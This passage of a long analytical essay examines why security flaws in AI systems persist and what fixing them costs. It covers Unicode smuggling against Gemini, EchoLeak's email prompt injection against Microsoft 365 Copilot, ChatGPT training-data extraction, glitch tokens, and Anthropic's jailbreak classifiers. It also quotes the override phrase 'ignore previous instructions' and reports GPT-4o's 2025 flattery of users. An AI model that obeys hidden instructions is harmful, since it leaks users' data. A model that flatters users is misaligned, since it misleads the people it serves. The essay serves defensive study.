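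One of the 41 flaws was in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for connecting language models to data. The toolkit ran database queries written by a model without checking them, so an attacker who influenced the model could create files on the machine. The developers fixed this with a database feature that blocks the dangerous operation itself. When Ma and colleagues gave the same flaw to an AI coding agent, the agent instead blocked a list of suspicious words, which also rejected harmless queries containing the word "attach".

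The researchers tested 20 coding agents, each a combination of coding tool and model, on both groups of flaws. A repair counted only if it stopped every test attack and left the program's normal functions working. On average, the agents repaired 25.8 percent of the flaws that involved a model and 36.6 percent of the others. The odds of repair were 0.58 times as high for flaws that involved a model, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.96. When the researchers applied all their controls together, including programming language and severity, the ratio rose to 0.78, but they give no interval for that figure. Flaws that involve a model are probably harder for the agents to repair, but the difference may be modest.

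This is good evidence that flaws involving a model can be harder to repair even when nobody retrains the model. It can't show how often such flaws stay open, because every flaw in the collection already had a patch. One has to follow individual cases to see what happens when no patch arrives.

### Perspective: evasion since 2017

The oldest of these cases involves Perspective, Google's service for scoring how abusive a comment is. In February 2017, within days of its launch, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that people could lower a comment's score by misspelling the abusive words or adding punctuation inside them. Google welcomed the research and said Perspective was at a very early stage. The following year, researchers at Aalto University in Finland found that removing the spaces between words and adding a friendly word also worked. In 2021, Boucher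 and his co-authors evaded the service with hidden characters.

Google eventually replaced the model behind Perspective. In 2022 its researchers described a new version that reads text character by character instead of using a fixed list of words and fragments, partly so that it would cope better with disguised spellings. Cleaning the text first can remove invisible characters, but no simple rule covers all the ways people misspell an insult, so a vendor has to train the model on such spellings. Of the cases in this section, Perspective most clearly needed retraining, and Google funded the work.

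Google has since announced that it will end Perspective after 2026. Withdrawing a vulnerable system counts as a fix, whatever the reason, but websites that relied on Perspective will need another classifier, which people may be able to fool in the same ways.

### Invisible characters in search engines and assistants

Google Translate had improved its handling of hidden characters by the time Boucher finished his thesis. To test search engines, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Big Brother*, put a copy of Simple English Wikipedia on the web with eight versions of each article. One version was clean, and the others contained invisible characters, look-alikes, direction controls or deletions. They asked Google and Bing to index 100 of the articles, and after a year of trying, Google still hadn't indexed every page.

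They then searched for an article's ordinary title, to see whether an engine could still find the altered page, and for the altered title, to see whether someone who copied it from a social media post would be taken to that page. A person spreading false claims about a drug could exploit an engine that matches altered text by publishing a doctored version of the drug's name, so that anyone who copied and searched for it would find only that person's websites.

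Google usually found pages containing two invisible characters, the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. It generally missed pages containing a third, the zero-width space, and pages containing look-alike characters or direction controls. Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search program that organisations run themselves, treated every altered page as different from the original.

The researchers also tested the chatbots that Microsoft and Google had just added to their search products. Look-alike characters and direction controls almost always changed which websites the chatbots cited. Google's search engine handled the zero-width joiner and non-joiner well, but Google had not carried that handling over to its Bard chatbot, which these characters also affected, though less often.

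These results describe the products as they were in 2023, before assistants could routinely read their users' email and calendars. By 2025, a related trick, usually called ASCII smuggling, had made hidden characters more dangerous. Unicode includes invisible "tag" characters that mirror the basic ASCII character set, and many language models read them as normal letters. An attacker can therefore hide a whole sentence that only the model reads, rather than just garble a word.

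FireTail, a company that sells security monitoring for AI systems, tested six assistants with text containing hidden characters. Cybersecurity News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable. FireTail told Google on 18 September 2025 and published its findings after Google replied that it would take no action.

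Google argued that the Gemini flaw was social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person rather than the software, so users have to protect themselves. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports Google's refusal to fix the flaw but illustrates it with white text on a white background, a different trick that removing invisible characters would not stop.

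The argument has some force when a user pastes a suspicious message into a chatbot, but less when the assistant fetches the text itself. Writing as vict0ni, the researcher who found the flaw describes calendar invitations whose hidden text changed what Gemini told the user about a meeting, including who had organised it. This worked even if the user hadn't accepted the invitation, and the entry looked ordinary in the calendar, so it is hard to say what the user should have done differently.

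In January 2026, FireTail tested a similar trick, which hides text behind an emoji. The table combines the results published in FireTail's *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) with those of the earlier test.

| Assistant | Tag characters, 2025 | Emoji, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Resisted | Resisted |
| Claude | Resisted | Resisted |
| Copilot | Resisted | No result given |
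| DeepSeek | Vulnerable | Resisted |
| Gemini | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Grok | Vulnerable | Vulnerable on the second attempt |
| Meta's assistant | No result given | Resisted |

The results come from one company with a product to sell, and the remark about Grok's second attempt suggests that the company made only a few attempts per assistant. Since the two tests used different characters, DeepSeek's better result in 2026 doesn't show that its makers fixed the earlier flaw.

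All of these assistants are language models that would be expensive to retrain, but their makers can fix this flaw without retraining them. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*, a post on a security researcher's blog, reports that a few vendors had already dealt with tag characters at the API level, in the code that receives text before the model does. The post also mentions real attacks of this kind on Microsoft Copilot, which later resisted FireTail's test. Google's search engine and translator show that its engineers know how to handle hidden characters, but the company left Gemini vulnerable because it decided that the report didn't describe a security flaw.

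### Ray: a disputed flaw and its exploitation

Anyscale, the company behind Ray, took a similar position, and attackers took advantage of it. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing jobs, such as training a model, across many machines. In 2023, researchers reported several vulnerabilities to Anyscale. One of them, CVE-2023-48022, allows anyone who can reach a Ray installation over the network to run code of their choice by submitting a job, without logging in.

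Anyscale fixed the other flaws reported to it but disputed this one. According to its documentation, operators should run Ray only inside a closely controlled network, and the lack of a login was a long-standing design decision. The company said it would add authentication in a later version as an extra layer of protection. The CVE catalogue recorded the flaw as disputed.

In March 2024, the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray installations since at least September 2023. They had taken over machines to mine cryptocurrency and could read passwords and other data belonging to the companies that ran them. The flaw had an identifier, but Oligo pointed out that many security scanners didn't alert users to it because the catalogue marked the entry as disputed.

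Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025, in which the attackers' software spread from one Ray installation to the next. Oligo counted more than 230,000 installations reachable from the internet. At about the same time, Anyscale released Ray 2.52, which lets operators require a secret token before Ray accepts a job. Operators had to turn this on, so an up-to-date installation could still be open to anyone.

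Ray's flaw was a missing login check, which is unrelated to weights or training data. Login checks are among the best-understood features in software, yet Ray didn't get one for about two years, and then only as an option. Anyscale's position had some merit, since many programs are safe only behind a firewall. But by March 2024, many operators were clearly not following the documentation, and requiring a login by default would have protected them even if they hadn't read it.

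### EchoLeak: a flaw fixed within months

Microsoft responded quite differently to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that searches a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the outsider. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

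Microsoft rated the flaw critical, gave it the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers by May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no affected customers. The researchers published the details in June. The fix took four to five months, which is slow by Chrome's standards but close to normal at the Zero Day Initiative.

The attack had to get past a filter for hidden instructions and then restrictions on the links and images that Copilot could display. Microsoft could tighten both without retraining the main model. But these changes were mitigations, so an attacker could still find another route.

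In August 2026, researchers described a new attack that made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password from a user's inbox, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026). The article also describes a separate attack that made Grok leak users' chats and personal information. The researchers had told Grok's maker, xAI, about this attack in June, and it still worked when the article appeared on 20 August.

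## Retraining a model: what it costs and what it fixes

Many of the flaws that stayed open for years could have been fixed in ordinary code. Others, such as the tendency to obey instructions in a stranger's email, lie in the model's weights. Boucher's first explanation, the cost of retraining, could apply to these, but the cost depends on the method. Training a large model from scratch costs millions of dollars. Fine-tuning an existing model on examples of the failure can cost less than $100 in computing, and most of the expense is then in collecting the examples, testing the result and getting it to users.

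### Collecting examples

Suppose a vendor runs an email assistant on its own language model, and a researcher reports that the assistant obeys instructions hidden in incoming mail. To retrain the model, the vendor needs thousands of emails with hidden instructions phrased and placed in different ways, each paired with the reply the assistant should have given. If the vendor trained on the reported email alone, the model might learn to ignore only that wording. The vendor also needs harmless emails that contain legitimate requests, or the model may learn to ignore those too.

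Writing 10,000 examples at five minutes each would take employees about 830 hours and cost about $33,000 at $40 an hour. A language model can do much of this faster. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairing faulty tokens, used one model to write test passages and to judge whether other models' answers were unsafe. Its judgements agreed with people's 93 percent of the time. That may be good enough for training data, but somebody should still check the final test by hand.

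Training examples of some attacks are scarce. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. Their 2020 paper, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, notes that a standard dataset for recognising faked voice recordings held only 18,000 clips, compared with over 65,000 in one for transcribing speech. Attackers can produce far more kinds of fake than either number reflects.

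### The arithmetic of training

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights, and an operation is a single addition or multiplication. During training, processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how each weight should change takes about four more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits this approximation to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, and *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to 13 open models. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula includes only those weights.

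Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the vendor then fine-tunes it on the 10,000 emails. If each email is 1,000 tokens long and the model goes through the set ten times, it processes 100 million tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations. The fine-tune needs 150,000 times less computing than the original training because it processes that many times fewer tokens.

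Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, has a version of exactly this size. According to *Apertus* (2025), training that version took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, 7 percent more than the formula gives. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the processors used for training. Including failures and downtime, which that figure omits, its makers estimate that training takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs.

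*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 6 million hours would cost $12 million. At the same speed, the fine-tune would take about 37 GPU-hours and cost about $75. Engineers rarely get the settings right the first time, but even a hundred attempts would cost only about $7,500.

Between these extremes, a vendor can continue pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, or repeat post-training, the later stages that turn that model into an assistant. The table lists the same price for all four options.

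| Training run | Model size | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on 100 million tokens (calculated) | 70 billion | 37 | $75 |
| Post-training, *Olmo 3* | 32 billion | 220,000 | $440,000 |
| Continued pretraining, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) | 70 billion | 1.5 million | $3 million |
| Pretraining from scratch, *Apertus* | 70 billion | 6 million | $12 million |

The last column is only a rough guide because the projects used different GPUs and because it leaves out a lot of work. The Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million GPU-hours, but its logged training runs account for only about 2 million. The rest has to cover post-training, testing, experiments and idle machines.

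The $4.6 million estimate that Lohn and Hoffman cited for retraining GPT-3 is out of date. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. At Apertus's training speed and $2 an hour, the same run would now cost around $560,000. But models have grown a great deal since GPT-3, so vendors haven't necessarily saved anything.

Vendors are unlikely to spend millions of dollars and three months retraining a model to fix one reported flaw. If only full retraining can fix it, the flaw will usually have to wait until the vendor trains its next model. If fine-tuning can fix it, computing costs are a poor reason to leave it unpatched.

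### Testing, release and retirement

After fine-tuning, the assistant may ignore hidden instructions but be worse at summarising contracts or answering in Polish. To find out, the vendor has to test abilities unrelated to the reported vulnerability, and small declines are hard to detect. Suppose the old model gets 90 percent of a certain kind of question right and the new one gets 89 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the vendor needs about 15,000 questions per model, or fewer if both models answer the same ones.

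If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, one such test takes about a twentieth as much computing as the fine-tune. Fifty tests, covering different languages and tasks, would take about two and a half times as much as the fine-tune. Models that reason at length before answering take more computing to test, and *Olmo 3* gives this as one reason testing took a larger share of computing during post-training.

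People's time probably costs more than the computing. Somebody has to read the new model's answers, investigate failures and decide whether a small decline in performance matters. If they reject the model, the engineers change the training examples or the settings and start again. Few figures for this work are public. Olmo 3's post-training took about nine days, during which the team ran each stage several times with different settings. A company with paying customers would presumably want to check more.

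Tang and colleagues argue that vendors avoid changing a model once it is in service because any change can invalidate their tests. They say most vendors run a frozen copy, which they have tested together with the software around it. The argument is plausible, but the paper includes no survey of vendors to support it, and Tang and colleagues are promoting a repair that leaves the model unchanged.

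Releasing the new model takes more time. A cautious vendor gives it to a small share of users first and watches for complaints, because testers can't anticipate everything that millions of people will ask. Meanwhile, everyone else still uses the vulnerable version. Many business customers also pin their applications to a particular version so that the model's behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. The vendor may have to run both versions for months, and the vulnerable one stays in use until the last customer switches.

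A later update can also undo the repair. Some organisations retrain their models continually on new data, and Musser and colleagues point out that both attacks and mitigations may then fail to carry over from one version to the next. Engineers therefore have to keep their examples and tests and reuse them with each update.

### Software that depends on the old model

Other programs may rely on a model's outputs, including outputs it produced years ago. For example, a photo service might use a model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then store the lists to find similar pictures later. A retrained model produces different numbers for the same picture, so the service can't compare new lists with old ones.

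Evtimov and colleagues found dependencies of this kind in the systems they examined. Teams had to keep an old model running beside its replacement, and couldn't adapt the surrounding code, until the new model had processed enough data. This ruled out quick patches, so exploitable flaws in the models often persisted for long periods. The researchers don't name the products or say how long the delays lasted, and their paper predates today's chatbots. Still, few outsiders have had that kind of access, and their explanation for the delays doesn't depend on the cost of training.

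A program can depend on a model without storing anything. Suppose a mail program deletes every message that a spam model scores above 0.9. A retrained model might be better at telling spam from ordinary mail but score everything slightly higher, and the program would then start deleting legitimate messages. In 2014, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Any input or setting in a machine-learning system can influence every output, so engineers can't change one part and count on the rest to behave as before.

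Ordinary software has dependencies too, but programmers can often confine a change. A function patched to reject overlong input still returns the same results for all other input. A retrained spam model still takes in a message and returns a score, so its interface with the mail program is unchanged, but every score may have shifted a little.

Retraining can also fail to fix a flaw when several models work together. Evtimov and colleagues found that vulnerabilities often came from the rules that combined the models' outputs, and making each model more accurate didn't fix them. They recommended leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers can update faster.

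### Tokens the model never learned

Fine-tuning teaches a model from examples, so it tends to miss anything the examples don't contain, such as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than the one they use to train the model. A username that is common in the tokenizer's text, such as the notorious "SolidGoldMagikarp", can get its own token and then hardly appear in the training text.

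A model represents each token with a list of weights called an embedding. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the training text. If it never appears, the embedding stays near its starting values or shrinks towards zero. If a user then types the token, the model receives an embedding it has never learned to interpret, and it may answer with nonsense or talk about something else. Land and Bartolo warn that attackers could use such tokens to get around a model's guardrails.

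"Fishing for Magikarp" (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found undertrained tokens in all 24 models it examined, typically between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary. A mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's seems to matter a lot. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for both, had only 10 confirmed cases. OLMo, which used the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, had 178.

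Fine-tuning on ordinary text does little for glitch tokens because ordinary text seldom contains them. *Bit-level BPE* (2025) changed a model's tokenizer, fine-tuned the model on about nine million Japanese examples, and reported as a negative result that it still had undertrained tokens. A vendor can instead write examples for each faulty token, but this repairs only some of them. Tang and colleagues tested GlitchCleaner, which trains a small add-on to the model, and it repaired an average of 70.7 percent of glitch tokens across ten models.

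Tang and colleagues tried repairing two models by editing their tokenizers, which looks easier than retraining, but this made both models worse overall. A tokenizer builds long tokens by joining shorter ones according to a list of rules. They deleted the rules that create faulty tokens so that the model would receive the shorter pieces, which it can handle. In one model, deleting the rule that forms "rastructure" also prevented the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure", a normal token. On Meta's Llama 3.1, the deletions repaired 37 percent of the faulty tokens but broke 10 percent of the normal ones. Because normal tokens are far more numerous, the total number of faulty tokens rose.

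Their own method, GlitchPatch, keeps the tokenization rules and swaps in a replacement only when a known glitch token appears in the input. To find a replacement for each glitch token, a program tries different sequences of good tokens that spell the same text and keeps the one the model handles best. One model described "fortawesome" as a fort-building game, but correctly described it as an icon library once the program supplied a better sequence. GlitchPatch repaired 85.1 percent of the glitch tokens and broke none of the normal ones, because it leaves those unchanged.

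These percentages cover more than undertrained tokens. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard, the smaller Llama 3.1 model has 22,026 glitch tokens, about 40 times as many as Land and Bartolo confirmed in its predecessor. Many are probably words that the model understands but can't spell. The repair rate also overstates the practical benefit. In tests on five models with glitch tokens placed in questions, copying tasks and code, GlitchPatch raised accuracy from 45 to 68 percent, which left almost a third of the answers wrong.

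Even full retraining may leave glitch tokens in place, because vendors often reuse a tokenizer. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, uses a tokenizer that extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Because OpenAI published the gpt-oss weights, outsiders can look for tokens whose embeddings hardly changed during training and try them on the company's closed models. Finke (2025) used the gpt-oss embeddings to pick out a glitch token in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. When he asked GPT-5 to repeat it, the model replied with an unrelated word in Malayalam.

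Replacing the tokenizer gets rid of the old glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo found that strings that confused Claude 2.1 had no effect on the Claude 3 models, which apparently used a different tokenizer. But a new tokenizer can have glitch tokens of its own. GPT-4o came with a new vocabulary, and Land and Bartolo found undertrained tokens in it too, including several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements.

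### Blocking an attack or removing the flaw

Engineers can list glitch tokens and test each one. Most flaws in the weights are less well defined, and the usual way to train against them is adversarial training. Engineers generate attacks on the model, pair them with the correct answers and train on the result, often repeating the process as the model improves. For an image classifier, a program searches for the small change to each picture that most confuses the current model. If the search takes ten steps, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as it would without the search.

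Adversarial training can also make the model worse at its normal work, as happened to the competition winner that Lohn and Hoffman described. A common explanation is that classifiers rely on faint patterns that are useful in ordinary pictures but easy for an attacker to alter, so a model that learns to ignore them loses information. By contrast, the three rival repairs that Tang and colleagues tested on glitch tokens lowered general test scores by less than 0.2 percentage points, but those repairs had a much narrower target.

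Retraining also covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Evtimov and colleagues describe cars that stopped or left their lane when somebody projected fake road signs and lane markings onto the road. Retraining on such images can often fix that problem, but attackers then look for another. The researchers noted that attackers who knew how a defence worked had repeatedly beaten image classifiers that scored well for robustness. In most of the more recent tests of defences trained into language models, attackers also succeeded once they adapted.

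Retraining a model can hide a flaw without removing it. For example, language models memorise some passages of their training data, including people's contact details. Vendors fine-tune chatbots to behave like assistants, which makes them much less likely to recite those passages. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got ChatGPT to recite them anyway. They asked it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and after a while it began to produce other text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. They extracted over 10,000 different passages for $200.

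They then prompted the chat model with the beginning of each of the 1,000 longest passages. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in 3.5 percent of cases, even though it had already output every one of these passages. A sibling model with less chat training did so in 75 percent. The researchers concluded that both models had memorised the passages during pretraining and that fine-tuning was too short to remove them. OpenAI hadn't released the original model, so the researchers couldn't test it directly, but it is hard to see how else the sibling could have reproduced the text.

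The blog post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* distinguishes the exploit, which is asking the model to repeat a word endlessly, from the vulnerability, which is that the model memorises text and can be made to release it. A vendor can stop the exploit by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering them out, but someone may find another way to extract the same passages.

To remove the memorised text, a vendor would probably have to change how it pretrains the model. One known remedy is to delete duplicates from the training data, since models tend to memorise text they see often. Nasr and colleagues compared versions of the open model Pythia trained with and without duplicates, and found that removing them only slightly reduced the amount of text they could extract. A vendor could therefore pay for full retraining and still have much of the problem.

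The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the company had mitigated it. The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* describes a reporter's attempt to repeat the attack after publication. OpenAI's copy of GPT-3.5 kept repeating the word. A copy of the model in Microsoft's Azure cloud still broke off and produced random text, though the reporter couldn't tell whether any of it was training data. It was one informal test, but it suggests that the mitigation hadn't reached every place the model was running.

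### Undoing a bad update

Vendors can change a deployed model quickly when they already have a suitable replacement. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers had thought its behaviour felt slightly off. On 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

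OpenAI could roll back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without collecting examples, training anything or checking for new regressions, because the previous version had been serving the same users a few days earlier. Makers of ordinary software withdraw faulty updates in much the same way. But a rollback removes only what the update introduced. Earlier versions of GPT-4o were also open to prompt injection, so OpenAI had no safe version to restore for a flaw like that.

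## Fixes that leave the model unchanged

A vendor that has no safe version to restore, and doesn't want to retrain, can change the software around the model. It can clean the text before it reaches the model, use a smaller model to check the conversation, or restrict what the application does with the model's output. The flaw stays in the weights, but the product may be safe enough to use.

### Cleaning the text

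Hidden characters do their damage at the tokenizer, but Boucher recommends cleaning the text before it gets there because he doubts that a better tokenizer would be enough. If the vendor adds the zero-width space to the vocabulary, the word "technology" with that character inside it still reaches the model in pieces, separated by a token that was rare in the training data. Reordered text also still arrives in the wrong order.

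The simplest rule deletes any character on a fixed list of invisible characters. The 24 that *Fall of Giants* identified would fit in a few lines of code. Text without them passes through unchanged, so the model's output stays the same and the vendor only has to test text that contains them. Retraining, by contrast, can change the model's output for any text.

Deletions are also easy to handle. The program can apply the backspaces, as a screen would, and pass the remaining text to the model. Boucher suspects that few applications have any legitimate use for these characters.

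Look-alike characters are harder to handle. A program could replace each unusual character with the common one it resembles, but Unicode is so large that compiling the list is daunting. Another rule looks for words that mix alphabets. Multilingual people often switch languages within a sentence but rarely within a word, so a "paypal" with one Cyrillic letter is suspicious. If the program deletes such words, an attacker can make any word disappear by altering one letter. Boucher suggests stopping with an alarm or, where that isn't practical, converting the stray letters to the word's main alphabet. The rule still misses look-alikes within one alphabet, such as a capital I and a lower-case l.

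With reorderings, deleting the control characters doesn't change what the model receives. In the bank transfer example, the model still gets account 4321. But if the program also displays the cleaned text, the user now sees 4321 too and may notice. Boucher's more general defence rearranges the stored characters to match their left-to-right order on the screen. Applied to all text, this would give the model Hebrew and Arabic backwards, because computers store both in reading order and display them from right to left. A vendor would have to limit the rule to passages where somebody has overridden the normal direction.

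Optical character recognition (OCR), the technique that turns scanned pages into text, makes most of these separate rules unnecessary. The program draws the incoming text as an image, reads the image back and gives the result to the model, which therefore receives roughly what a person would see. Boucher tried this on the 500 sentences from his translation test, in all four altered forms. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used look-alikes.

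OCR sometimes misread ordinary sentences, which made their translations worse. The translations' BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation, fell by 6.2 percent. OCR also takes extra computing for every sentence, and because it can misread anything, the vendor has to test everything again, as it would after retraining. Boucher expects better OCR software to reduce the loss in quality. But he tested English sentences in a single font that the OCR program had been tuned to read, and the loss would probably be larger for a service that accepts dozens of scripts.

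If a person is present, the software can warn them. In their search-engine study, Boucher and colleagues point out that a regular expression, a short search pattern that most programming languages support, can detect nearly all of these tricks. The search box could highlight the suspicious characters, much as GitHub now does with source code.

### Deleting tag characters, and what breaks

Tag characters, the invisible copies of ordinary letters that carried hidden sentences into Gemini, are about the easiest case for a filter because Unicode keeps them in one block of 128 positions. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, a post by security engineers at Amazon's cloud business, gives a few lines of Python that drop any character whose number falls inside that block. In the post's example, an email contains an invisible instruction to delete the user's inbox, and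 the code removes the instruction before the model reads the email.

The same characters have one ordinary use, in the emoji for certain flags. The emoji for England's flag consists of a black flag, the tag letters g, b, e, n and g, and a closing tag. If a program deletes the tags, only the black flag is left. The flags of Scotland and Wales break in the same way. AWS considers this a minor loss, which seems reasonable. The program can remove the tags from the model's copy of a message and leave the one on the user's screen unchanged. It could also make an exception for a black flag followed by one of the three known sequences.

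Vendors have had time to work this out. In March 2024, 18 months before FireTail reported the Gemini flaw to Google, the security company Robust Intelligence (2024) wrote that these flags were the only legitimate use left for tag characters.

Even a filter this small can have bugs. AWS found that a version often recommended for Java programs lets some tag characters through, and published a corrected one. The filter also targets only tag characters, so white-on-white text and FireTail's emoji trick would still get through.

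Many languages need other invisible characters. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to stop two letters from joining inside a word. The Persian for "a letter" (the kind one posts) and the Persian for "names of" have the same letters in the same order and differ only in the position of the non-joiner, so a filter that deletes it makes them identical. In Hindi and other languages with Indic scripts, joiners and non-joiners control how a cluster of consonants is written. Arabic and Hebrew writers need direction marks when the automatic ordering goes wrong, for example when a sentence ends with an English product name and a punctuation mark.

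A vendor with users in these languages therefore needs rules that depend on the neighbouring letters. The program might keep a non-joiner between two Persian letters and delete one between two Latin letters. Writing such rules is still ordinary programming, but someone on the team has to know the scripts, and people who read them have to check the results.

These languages may also explain why, in the search-engine study, Google usually found pages containing joiners and non-joiners but missed those containing zero-width spaces. Many people type Persian without the non-joiner, so a search engine has to match both spellings anyway. Google may have solved that part of the problem for its Persian users rather than to stop attacks.

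### Screening with a second model

Unlike Unicode's invisible characters, which are limited in number, dangerous requests can be phrased in endless ways, so vendors train a separate classifier to recognise these requests and the answers to them. The best published figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and uses classifiers against jailbreaks. These are prompts that get a model to give answers its maker trained it to refuse.

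Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two generations of this system. For both, the company wrote a "constitution", a set of rules about what is allowed, and used it to generate artificial training examples. The rules might permit help with chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making a nerve agent. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and made the model refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless queries.

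*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced both drawbacks. The old system checked the user's prompt and the model's answer separately, so an answer in code words could look harmless. A single classifier that read the prompt and answer together caught more attacks but needed 50% more computing than the old system.

Next they put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the better classifier, which makes the decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little more computing but doesn't annoy the user, so the first stage can raise many of them. In this version, it passed on about 10 percent of traffic.

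Finally, they replaced the first stage with a linear probe. While a model writes, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers that it normally discards. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has already computed the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. In training, the researchers averaged its scores over neighbouring tokens so that a whole conversation would not be flagged because of one odd word.

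The table shows how much computing each version added and how often paid testers found a serious vulnerability. A vulnerability counted as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Version | Added computing | Serious holes found | Attempts | Holes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 23.7% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
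| One classifier reading both | About 36% (calculated) | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | About 7% (calculated) | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | About 1% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The fall in cost is large and fairly certain, but the improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few holes. If the final version were no better than the first, testers would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding at most one hole in 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions, for the final version. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme found some for the previous version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

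Anthropic also reports that the final version refuses only 0.05 percent of harmless queries. In the paper, that figure is the share of real traffic the classifiers flagged when the company ran them without letting them block anything. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower. On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.05 percent would mean 5,000 flagged exchanges, compared with 38,000 at the first generation's rate of 0.38 percent.

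Screening can cost more than retraining. Suppose a company spends $10 million a month on running its chatbot. The first-generation classifiers would have added about $2.4 million to that, and the newest would add about $100,000. The fine-tuning run discussed earlier needed $75 of computing. Screening mostly saves the company testing. A classifier can block an answer but can't make the chatbot worse at Polish, so the company mainly has to check how often it blocks the wrong thing. The company loses some of that advantage with a probe, which depends on one model's internal numbers, because it has to train a new probe whenever the model changes.

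These results concern questions about weapons, which differ sharply from most of what people ask a chatbot. Instructions hidden in email are harder to distinguish from ordinary text because ordinary email is full of instructions. EchoLeak got past the filter Microsoft had built to catch hidden instructions.

### Limiting what the application may do

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues for assuming that some attacks will always get through. In it, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the older database flaw it resembles.

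In SQL injection, a visitor to a website might type part of a database command into the surname box, and the database would run it. The standard repair is a parameterised query, in which the program sends a command with a gap in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats whatever fills the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command. Like a bounds check, this works for every possible input.

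A language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. Suppose a recruiter's software tells a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of them. Many chat systems insert markers to show where each piece of text came from, but the model has only learned to give those markers some weight, and nothing in the software forces it to follow them.

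The usual defences, according to David C, are detecting attacks, training models to put the operator's instructions first, and labelling outside text as data. He sees them all as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He is particularly wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can always reword "ignore previous instructions".

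The argument shows that vendors can't currently guarantee safety. It doesn't show how low the failure rate could go, and a model that failed on one attack in a million would be good enough for many purposes. But an attacker who can try many wordings will search for one that works, so the lack of a guarantee is a serious problem for a system that handles money or medical records.

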